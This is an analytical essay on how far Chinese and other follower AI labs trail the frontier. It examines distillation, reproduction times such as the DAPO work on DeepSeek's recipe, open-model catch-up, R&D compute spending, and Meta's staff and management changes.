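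A high score alone cannot show how much of K3's ability came from a teacher model. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds good training of its own, so a Chinese model that beats an American one on some test may still have learned a good deal from the American model's outputs.

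The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to, because terms such as "core" and "small degree" don't specify amounts that can be compared. If distillation cut the compute a lab needs by a factor of three, the lab would still have to do the rest of the work, as Lambert and Millidge insist, but losing that saving could delay it by several months, as Anthropic implies. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily measure the effect as a time gap, and the public record supports him. SCSP regards Chinese distillation as a threat, but it acknowledges that Chinese labs have made real engineering gains and that benchmark data cannot separate these from gains due to distillation. Its chart shows the US lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November 2025. Distillation, chip supplies and the leaders'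 own methods all changed over those two years, so the changes in the lead have several possible explanations.

### Dividing capability by source

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer try to divide Chinese AI capability into homegrown and US-derived parts. They want to know how the gap would change if American labs deliberately slowed down. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to restrict.

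| Source of capability | Group | What it gives a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic compute | Homegrown | Chips |
| Domestic talent | Homegrown | Ability and tacit skill |
| Domestic data | Homegrown | Data |
| Smuggled compute | US-derived | Chips |
| Distillation | US-derived | Results of the leader's skill, mostly without the method |
| Purchased reinforcement-learning tasks | US-derived | Data |
| Espionage and returning researchers | US-derived | Documents from the first, tacit skill from the second |
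| Use of US models in daily work | US-derived | Faster research |

The last column, which is not part of their scheme, shows that people with know-how appear in both groups, as do chips and data, so the division does not isolate tacit skill. A finding that half of a model's capability was US-derived would help predict the effect of an American slowdown, but it would not show whether the other half came from skilled staff or domestic chips.

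Soon after Kimi K3's release, the independent researcher Gavin Leech roughly estimated how much different factors contributed to it. mtslive's *America First* reported his estimates but said it was unclear how confident he was in them, and called the whole exercise speculation without much empirical basis. It proposed regularly measuring how much of each non-US release comes from the public abilities of US models. Any such percentage would be hard to interpret because the factors can depend on each other. For example, a teacher model's examples may be useful only to a lab with good reinforcement learning.

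### The missing experiment

None of these results compares the same lab, using the same recipe and compute, with and without a rival's outputs. Such an experiment would start from one pretrained model whose training text contained as little AI writing as possible. The lab would post-train one copy with the rival's outputs and a second with the same number of tokens from human experts or the lab's own model, so that the copies didn't also differ in the amount of data. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the lab would count the compute spent on generating data as well as on training.

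The researchers would then give the weaker copy more compute until it matched the stronger one. The extra compute would be the amount saved by using the teacher, in the same unit as Epoch AI's estimate. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether the saving shrinks near the frontier, which is the range in dispute for Kimi K3.

The tests would have to be unfamiliar to both copies, because distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general, as Epoch AI warns. Chinese models show hints of this problem. Leech's earlier essay, *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, raises the possibility that they carry over less well to unseen tasks. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private questions to its index in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth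 in the world on the old version and was 12th on the new one by early December. The fall is not evidence of distillation, because newer American models had come out in the meantime and a lab can tune a model to familiar tests without training it on another model's outputs. It does show how much the choice of test could change the result of the experiment.

The late-2026 crackdown on distillation described in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cuts real labs off from a rival's outputs, but it coincides with pressure from export controls, so its effect is hard to isolate. In a controlled experiment, an experienced team and an inexperienced one could each train models with and without the rival's outputs. A larger gain for the inexperienced team would mean that the outputs were substituting for skill, while a larger gain for the experienced team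 would mean that using them well is itself part of the skill.

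## How long it takes to reproduce a known result

No lab has published a controlled comparison of experienced and inexperienced teams. But rival teams often try to match a result that a leader has announced, and the dates are usually public. If a rival succeeds after six months, missing know-how cannot have delayed it by more than six months. It probably caused less delay than that, because the time to match a result has several parts:

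time to match = wait before trying + wait for chips + time to work out missing know-how + training time + wait before release − head start

The total time a rival takes to reproduce a result is an upper limit on the delay caused by missing know-how only if the rival had no head start and fully matched the result. A lab that was already working on the same idea can match it within weeks, even though its know-how took years to build. If a lab has matched only most of the result, its time so far is a minimum for a full match. Teams that give up have no completion date, so the recorded times come mostly from the more capable teams.

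### From DeepSeek's recipe to DeepSeek's score

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, comes closest to directly measuring what a written training recipe leaves out. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained R1-Zero, the version of its reasoning model that learned by reinforcement learning alone. It also reported that the same approach brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to 47% on AIME 2024. *DAPO* reports that a plain implementation of DeepSeek's algorithm brought the same Qwen model to only 30%.

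The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against a group of the model's answers to the same question. The advantage of answer *i*, whose reward is r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A "clip" limits how much one round of training can change the probability of any token. Yu and colleagues kept this structure and changed details until their model outperformed DeepSeek's.

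| Change, in the order the team added it | Score on AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Loosen the clip for tokens that are becoming more likely | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight, however long its answer | 42 | +1 |
| Leave out questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 | +8 |

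Two of the changes concern answer length. Plain GRPO marks an answer wrong if it hits the length limit, which can penalize sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues first ignored such answers, then added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480.

The clip usually limits any increase in a token's probability to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Unusual lines of reasoning therefore hardly become more likely, and the model's answers soon become almost identical. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept the answers more varied.

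The largest gain came from a change that follows directly from the formula. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with more questions as the model improves. The team kept drawing new questions until each batch contained only those with mixed results.

The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team made the changes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The smaller gains could be partly noise, even though the team averaged scores over 32 attempts, but the original 17-point shortfall equals about five problems.

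A capable team with enough chips, the right base model and the published algorithm reached less than two-thirds of the reported score. Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details, and they cite several other groups that had trouble reproducing its results. Yet the missing details were easy to write down, since the five changes fit on a page. They became codified knowledge on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1 came out, when Yu's team released its code and data.

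The missing part of the recipe was probably undisclosed rather than tacit, because DeepSeek's engineers must have had their own settings in their code. An expanded version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives some of these settings. For the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clip limit to 10, which lets a token's probability rise from 1% to as much as 11%. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial, because a lower value hurts performance and a higher one can make training unstable. DeepSeek and ByteDance's team had evidently found the same weak point and dealt with it differently. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* on 17 September, six months after ByteDance's team released its solution.

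Readers can copy a published list of fixes without learning how to find such fixes themselves. Yu and colleagues describe how tiny changes in data or settings can grow into large differences, and changes that ought to help often don't. They watched the length of the answers, the rewards and the variety of the model's choices for early signs of trouble. They also found that rewards on the training questions were often only weakly related to accuracy on new ones. Knowing which of these measurements to worry about, and what to try next, is much closer to tacit skill than knowing any of the five settings.

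### A second team took another route

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese lab StepFun and Tsinghua University reached DeepSeek's score without these fixes. They trained the same Qwen model with PPO, an older algorithm, and a simple reward for correct answers, and it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024.

One team kept the usual clip limit of 20% but updated the model only once after each batch of answers. The clip limits how far the model can move from the version that generated the batch, so it has no effect on the first update. ByteDance's team made 16 updates per batch, so the limit did affect its training, and it had to solve a problem that the first team never encountered.

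Hu and colleagues also had a critical setting, λ, which controls how much direct credit for a correct final answer reaches earlier tokens. The credit shrinks by a factor of λ with each step back. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end gets 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of the credit. At λ = 1, it gets full credit, which matters when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Practitioners usually consider 1 a poor choice for other kinds of reinforcement learning, but here training was stable at 1 and unstable at 0.95.

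The other difference was the data. Hu and colleagues collected about 129,000 questions, compared with 17,000 for ByteDance's team, and found that training on a standard set of 7,500 soon stopped helping. They finished with 100 training steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

The 17-point shortfall is therefore the gap between the results of one reasonable set of choices and DeepSeek's, not the effect of a single secret. Another team's first attempt might have fallen short by more or less. Some of the shortfall may also have arisen because neither team had DeepSeek's training questions.

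Hu and colleagues at StepFun report that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but this doesn't mean they used a tenth of the computing, because each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek trained the Qwen model the same way as R1-Zero, the StepFun team used about 1.6 times as many answers in total as DeepSeek did.

That spring, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reported significant gains on a diverse range of base models, which showed that the approach also worked on models other than Qwen2.5-32B. It warned that ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may limit how well a model learns to reason. By July 2026, *Ring-Zero* (2026) had extended this kind of training to a trillion parameters. The two-month reproductions used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so a failed run took relatively little compute. Finding the same mistakes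 in a model the size of R1 could take much longer.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

Earlier cases give times for whole systems, and the followers had less to go on in some than in others.

| Leader's result | What outsiders knew | Follower | Time | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Design and training settings | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | Better |
| GPT-3 | The same | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | About equal |
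| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, late 2020) | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, from a small academic team | About 7 months | 80.3% against 90.2% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | That training a model to reason works, but not how | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Level with a later o1 in mathematics, behind in some other areas |

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces how GPT-3's capabilities spread. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, with a core team of 11 compared with OpenAI's 25, so nearly nine-tenths of the lag fell outside the project. During that time, chips improved and developers released free software for training large models, which helped reduce the estimated cost of the final training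 run from $12 million to $1.7 million.

Cottier found that, for most developers, the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by expertise. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but they seem not to have believed that making language models much larger would be so useful. Their delay was mostly in deciding to try, so it is weak evidence about their skill at training.

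The same missing information delays some teams more than others. OpenAI did not publish the training code for GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that publishing it would have saved Meta two weeks and EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, two months. EleutherAI never matched GPT-3; its largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Cottier also estimated roughly how much experience lowers the cost of replication. With about $10 million for computing (90% interval $3–30 million), a team of four with two years of relevant experience between them could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022. With about $2 million ($0.5–5 million), only the top three to seven labs could have done it, since they waste fewer runs and use their chips more fully. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that fivefold difference equals 7.8 months of growth. This overstates the value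 of skill, however, because the top labs also pay less for each chip-hour.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better test of what a team can do without the details. According to Epoch AI, the academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, worked from sets of related protein sequences and had a component designed to handle rotations in space. They did not know its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published RoseTTAFold.

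RoseTTAFold's developers took seven months to get close to AlphaFold 2's performance, including four weeks for the training run. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored ten points lower on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones. Epoch AI thinks AlphaFold 2 was probably more efficient even after accounting for compute, but nobody knows how much a longer run would have helped RoseTTAFold. Fully matching AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind's paper would have taken longer than seven months.

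OpenAI published o1's scores and a general account of the approach, but hid the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after o1-preview, using about a tenth of o1's estimated training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, which was only 34 days older. R1 scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%), but lower on difficult science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%).

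DeepSeek had some of the know-how behind R1 before o1-preview came out, since its researchers had published GRPO seven months earlier, in February 2024. That know-how may therefore have taken longer to build than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. If DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs, as US agencies allege, the 130 days also don't reflect its efforts alone.

Epoch AI also passes on a rumour that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, reproduced reasoning training about two weeks after the o1 announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, missing know-how caused less than a tenth of that delay, and the rest went on building and releasing a product. An outsider comparing release dates would then have greatly overestimated how long Anthropic lacked the know-how.

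### The value of knowing that something works

Even an announcement without details shows rivals where to look. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Testing them in random order takes (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 months on average, but a lab that knows which idea worked for a rival needs only one month.

Epoch AI compares reproducing a known result to running the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had shown it was possible. In Cottier's case studies, publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its spread more than sponsored computing or free software. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work on GPT-3 and on the predictable gains from scale, another developer would have needed about six months to make either discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

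A published score also helps a team know when to keep looking. ByteDance's researchers had a model at 30% and knew that DeepSeek had taken the same model to 47%. Without that number, they could reasonably have concluded that 30% was the method's limit. DeepSeek had no such target when it developed the method, so it had to judge for itself whether a poor result came from a bad idea or a bad setting.

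Reproduction times measure how well followers can find something they know exists, so they understate the leader's advantage in finding things nobody has found. But that advantage adds to a rival's lag mainly through the time copying takes. If the leader makes a new advance every few months and a follower needs four months to copy each one, the follower can stay about four months behind indefinitely, however good or bad it is at making its own discoveries.

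Outsiders needed two months to make DeepSeek's published recipe work. If that is typical, missing details would account for at most two of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. For an unpublished method such as o1's, the corresponding figure is about four months, including training time, but it comes from a single follower that was unusually capable and had a head start. Neither figure covers the many small improvements that leading labs never announce. Rivals may not know they lack these improvements, so they have no reason to record how long it takes to reproduce them.

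### Are followers getting faster?

If know-how now spreads more quickly, reproduction times should be falling. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that in each successive era, open models have caught up in about half the time they took in the previous one. It divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and averages the scores on four benchmarks typical of each era. It measures the time from the era's first leading closed model to the first open model that matches it.

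The last two columns below compare those times with how often leading closed labs released models.

| First closed model | Open model that matched it | Months | Average days between closed releases in that era | Catch-up time in closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 | 213 | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |
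| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 51 | 3.6 |

The drop from about 17 months to five or six is large, but the halving depends on which models are counted. If the latest era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the chosen tests, the time falls only from 8.5 months to six. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in about seven months, less than half the time an open model took to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo.

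The leaders have also sped up. Closed labs still make two to four releases before an open model matches the first model of an era, as they did in 2023 and 2024. If the leaders take smaller, more frequent steps, followers would match each one sooner even if they learned no faster. Followers also started the reasoning era closer to the leaders. The original R1 was 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2, though the two gaps come from different tests.

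The series also gives a much longer time for the reasoning era than DeepSeek's own comparison does. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek didn't match o1-preview until it updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In DeepSeek's comparison, the original R1 had already matched a later version of o1 on AIME in January. A lab can reproduce the most visible part of a result first and then need as long again to reproduce the rest.

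Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train for public benchmarks, and they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. Better distillation would also shorten the time open models take to match a leader's scores, even if no training skill were passed on. The series is good evidence that open models now do so sooner than they used to, but it cannot show that their developers have learned the leader's methods sooner.

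### What followers spend on experiments

Rival labs' budgets are another way to check how much they can copy from the leader. If papers, rumours and the leader's outputs supplied all the know-how a rival needed, it could skip most experiments and use nearly all its research compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

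| Company and period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs | Other research computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax spent a smaller part of its budget on experiments than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that copies. Anthropic says MiniMax also used Claude's outputs heavily. But Z.ai divided its budget between experiments and final runs in about the same proportions as OpenAI, and MiniMax's figures depend on an uncertain estimate for one of its video models, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's budget spent on final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat 12.2% as a lower bound, because they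 could remove those models' final runs but not the experiments behind them. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

The shares also don't show how much the labs' spending differed. Z.ai spent about $190 million on research computing other than final runs, while OpenAI spent $4.5 billion, about 24 times as much. Z.ai may have saved a great deal by knowing which of OpenAI's ideas had worked. But it may also have spent less because it had less money and fewer products, so the difference doesn't measure how much copying saved.

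The followers may have been rebuilding skill by trial and error in their experiments, and EleutherAI's history gives this some support. EleutherAI spent only about a third of its computing on preliminary work for its 20-billion-parameter model. One of its leading members told Cottier that it needed so little partly because the team had experience with similar, smaller models. Written knowledge also reduced the number of trials, since EleutherAI copied GPT-3's published settings when it lacked the resources to search for its own.

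The spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax cover much more than trial runs, including synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Some experiments must also have tested original ideas, which even a lab with OpenAI's skill would have to do. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys less computing.

The labs' own experiment logs would allow a better test. Runs that repeat a known method until it reaches the published score, as ByteDance's did on the way from 30% to 50%, are part of the cost of rebuilding know-how. If those runs took up most of Z.ai's $190 million, rebuilding know-how would be a major expense for the company. Estimating the delay would also require knowing how many of the runs happened one after another, because ten failed trials in parallel cost as much as ten in sequence but delay a lab far less.

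## Labs with ample chips that still fell behind, and what hired staff changed

Z.ai and MiniMax have far fewer chips than the American leaders, so a chip shortage can always explain some of their lag. That explanation is much weaker for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which all have enormous computing resources, can buy the same data as the leaders and can legally hire the leaders' staff.

When two labs have equal training compute, the compute term in the formula for a backward-looking lag is zero, so the whole lag comes from the difference in efficiency. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a lab that is seven months behind on equal compute is about 4.3 times less efficient than the leader. At 50-fold growth, it is about ten times less efficient. Efficiency includes data and unpublished methods as well as tacit skill, but the analyst doesn't have to estimate how many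 months of the lag come from a chip shortage.

In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) projected in July that Meta would have more AI computing than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. Meta uses much of that computing to recommend posts and generate advertisements. But even when they counted only the data centres they could confidently assign to Meta's AI lab, they expected the lab's training compute to be comparable to the leaders' in 2026 and 2027.

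### Four followers with plenty of chips

In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the best open model, it was about five months behind the leaders' trend on the ECI. By February 2026 it was 19.5 months behind. Its last major release, Llama 4, had come out about ten months earlier, in April 2025, so that model was roughly nine and a half months behind at release. Rivals with far fewer chips did better. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek came within two months in January 2025.

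xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the opposite experience. It launched in July 2023 and was about a month behind on the ECI two years later, when it released Grok 4. But Epoch AI judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which suggests that xAI made up for weaker methods with more computing. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, xAI looked slightly more efficient than OpenAI, but the margin of error was too wide to contradict Epoch AI's view. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since become a supplier of computing to its rivals. Kan and colleagues report that it sells Anthropic and Google $26 billion worth a year.

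Microsoft had plenty of chips and access to OpenAI's intellectual property, but Kan and colleagues say it failed to use that access effectively. This is the nearest real case to a lab that receives the leader's documents without the people who wrote them, and it suggests that documents and chips are not enough. The evidence is weak, because the claim takes up only half a sentence in an article about Meta, and Microsoft had less reason to build rival models when it could sell OpenAI's to its customers. Microsoft's small Phi models looked efficient in the regression partly because stronger models wrote much of their training text.

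Amazon also sells other companies' models, and its own model, Ergo, was about six months behind in December 2026.

Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending on computing for 2026, up 101% from the previous year, which implies about $72 billion in 2025.

| Lab | Computing | Main models | Measured gap | Other possible causes |
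|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta before the 2025 hiring | About $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025) | 5 months, then about 9.5 | Management, data, an unlucky run |
| Meta after the hiring | $145 billion planned for 2026 | Muse Spark (April 2026), Muse Wonder (October 2026) | At least 3 months in July 2026 | A new team still settling in |
| xAI | Enough by 2026 to sell $26 billion worth a year | Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) | About 1 month in July 2025 | Inefficient methods, offset by compute |
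| Microsoft | A large cloud business | Phi | No comparable figure | Could sell OpenAI's models |
| Amazon | 800 megawatts under construction at once for one Indiana project | Ergo (2026) | 177 days in December 2026 | Sells other labs' models |

### Meta before and after the hiring wave

Llama 4's poor reception led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to rebuild the company's AI research around new people. According to Kan and colleagues, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, mainly to hire its head, Alexandr Wang, and the best members of its evaluation team. By the end of June 2025, Meta had also hired at least 14 researchers from other labs, most from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic and Google. Some of Meta's offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

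If Meta had changed nothing else, the change in its lag would show how much the staff it hired brought with them. Its first new model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points on the firm's main index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and placed it behind only three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Part of that jump came from reasoning training, which Llama 4 Maverick lacked even though DeepSeek had described the method three months before Maverick's release. A fairer baseline would be a version of Llama 4 that Meta's old team had given reasoning training.

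Kan and colleagues were less impressed with Muse Spark. They found that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models released at about the same time, on most benchmarks. They called this a relative step backwards for Meta, whose earlier models had been the leading open models. Even Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark was not strong at agent tasks. On a test of office work, it scored 1427, against 1676 for GPT-5.4.

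Meta kept improving Muse Spark through the summer. Kan and colleagues tried version 1.1 just before its release on 9 July and thought it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at general agent work. Opus 4.6 was already available when the first Muse Spark came out, so Meta was still at least three months behind.

Scores on individual tests show where some of the quick gains came from. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 4 points to 18 because it declined to answer more often, while its accuracy hardly changed. Version 1.2 repeated the pattern, scoring 22 even though its accuracy fell from 41% to 38% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 1.3's index score rose in September, and the largest contribution came from one banking test, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rise from 35% to 52% in a month. An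 experienced post-training team can make changes like these quickly. The results show no comparable progress in factual accuracy, which depends mostly on pretraining.

Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and the size of its remaining gap again depended on the test. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) placed it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder, mostly private index, on which Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Muse Wonder scored 44, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta had told Axios that its new models did especially well on unfamiliar tasks (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*,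 2026), but the new index gives that claim little support.

### How much of Meta's recovery came from the new staff

Meta changed its computing and data as well as its staff. Fried reports that Meta produced Muse Wonder using Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre that was only partly running in July. In late May 2026, Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write reinforcement learning tasks full-time. Kan and colleagues compare this with Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such data, whose experts worked the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time jobs in the second quarter.

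Meta set up the new data group seven weeks after Muse Spark came out, so the group could not have helped with that model, though it may have contributed to Muse Wonder. April 2026 is therefore a better point of comparison than October, although spending on chips had already risen by April.

Comparing efficiency is better still, because it accounts for the extra chips. Meta says its team spent nine months rebuilding its training system, including the model's design, the optimisation method and the selection of data. The company claims it could then reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026).

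Other labs also became more efficient in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. If efficiency across the field grew tenfold that year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold gain would only have kept Meta from falling further behind. The older estimate of 2.83-fold covers only pretraining, but it may suit Meta's claim better because the changes Meta lists are mostly to pretraining. On that estimate, Meta gained 3.5-fold on the field, which is worth about six months of lag at *g* = 12. The rebuilding, including the effect of better data, therefore reduced Meta's lag by zero to six months.

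Meta might also have recovered somewhat without hiring anyone. Llama 4 was poor by Meta's own standards, and a lab usually does better after an unusually bad result. Meta's improvement since Llama 3.1 looks modest. It was five months behind in July 2024 and at least three months behind in July 2026, a gain of at most two months, although the two figures come from different tests. Llama 4 may also have been weaker than its scores suggested. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta was accused in April 2025 of training the model on test questions, which a Meta executive denied at the time.

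If a few people held most of OpenAI's know-how, their departure in the hiring wave should have slowed OpenAI down. Yet more than a year later, in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places on the new index. The people who stayed may have had the same know-how, so OpenAI kept it when researchers left for Meta. Alternatively, OpenAI's growing computing budget may have made up for the loss.

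### New labs with experienced founders

When experienced researchers leave a lab to start a company, they no longer have its code, chips or management. The time they need to reach a given level should therefore show how much experience alone helps. Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, built a system for training large models in less than a year.

| Lab | Founders' background | Level reached | Time since founding |
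|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (2023) | Google DeepMind and Meta | 4.6 months behind on the ECI, July 2024 | About 15 months |
| Mistral | Same | 17.8 months behind, February 2026 | Almost 3 years |
| xAI (2023) | Several leading labs, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 1 month behind, July 2025 | About 2 years |
| Reflection (2024) | Google DeepMind | Announced first model, Beam, October 2026 | About 2½ years |
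| Thinking Machines (2025) | OpenAI | 20 points on the new Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 21 months |

Mistral and xAI started within months of each other, both with experienced people, but xAI had far more computing power. Mistral got close to the leaders first, then fell back as the leaders moved to larger training runs. This fits the idea that a lab needs both skill and chips, and that experienced staff with a small budget can reach a respectable level quickly but can't stay near the front.

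Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The low score doesn't by itself show that experience is worth little, because the model is small and Artificial Analysis reports that no model it has tested scores higher with as few active parameters. Epoch AI found the reverse for Grok 3 and 4, which scored well but were large for what they achieved. xAI's staff would look more skilled than Thinking Machines' if judged on scores alone, but judging on efficiency might reverse that order.

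Thinking Machines also lost people while building its models. Meta hired its co-founder Andrew Tulloch and three members of its founding team, so the hiring that helped Meta also held back a lab to which it would be compared. The times in the table also depend on strategy. A company that spends its first year on tools for customers will release a large model later than one that starts training immediately, even if its researchers are just as good.

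### Management, strategy and luck

Lambert, who has led training teams, attributes many failures to organisation. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, written before Meta's recovery, he draws on private conversations with leaders at the main labs. A training team learns what works from its experiments, so researchers have to pass information up to the managers. The model gets worse if senior managers insist on including their own group's work before they allow a release, or order the team to follow a technical idea that the experiments don't support.

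A large company can therefore do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it into a good model. Lambert names Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team among those that seem to have got this right, and says Google took the longest. He thought at the time that Meta was still looking for a culture that made the most of its people and resources.

He advises keeping the core modelling team small, in one room if possible, and letting researchers build quickly on each other's results. Groups that don't need to work closely together, such as those that buy data or write tests, can grow much larger. He also warns against forcing each person's contribution into the final model and against overreacting to failed runs.

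Some of this is tacit skill held by a team. Lambert says that managing a large, risky run well is a coveted ability, and that the best employees inevitably hold a lot of know-how themselves. Anyone can read his list of rules, but a manager still has to recognise whether a failed run is a warning or ordinary bad luck. Other parts are not training skill. Directors who fight over territory may prevent employees who know how to train a better model from doing so.

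Tülu 3, a post-training project that Lambert worked on at Ai2, gives a rough idea of how long a team takes to get going. It ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team already had its own earlier recipes, yet Lambert estimates that it would have finished about a month sooner if it had been working on the same problem all year. So getting started again took up almost a quarter of an experienced team's project. Meta was assembling a new team from several employers, and must have lost more time than that for reasons unrelated to its members' skill.

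The project also shows how much work a written recipe saves. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models, but Lambert thinks two to four engineers could apply the published approach. He also thinks pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work. He still considers compute the largest single factor in success.

Data can also hold back a lab with plenty of chips. Kan and colleagues say that Anthropic has bought coding tasks more aggressively than any other lab, and that this is an important reason for its models' strength in coding. Leading labs pay over $5,000 for one good task. Meta has tried to produce such data by recording its own employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. After staff complained, it strengthened privacy protections and let them pause the recording for half an hour. A company without tens of thousands of office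 workers, or without their consent, could not collect the same data however skilled its researchers were.

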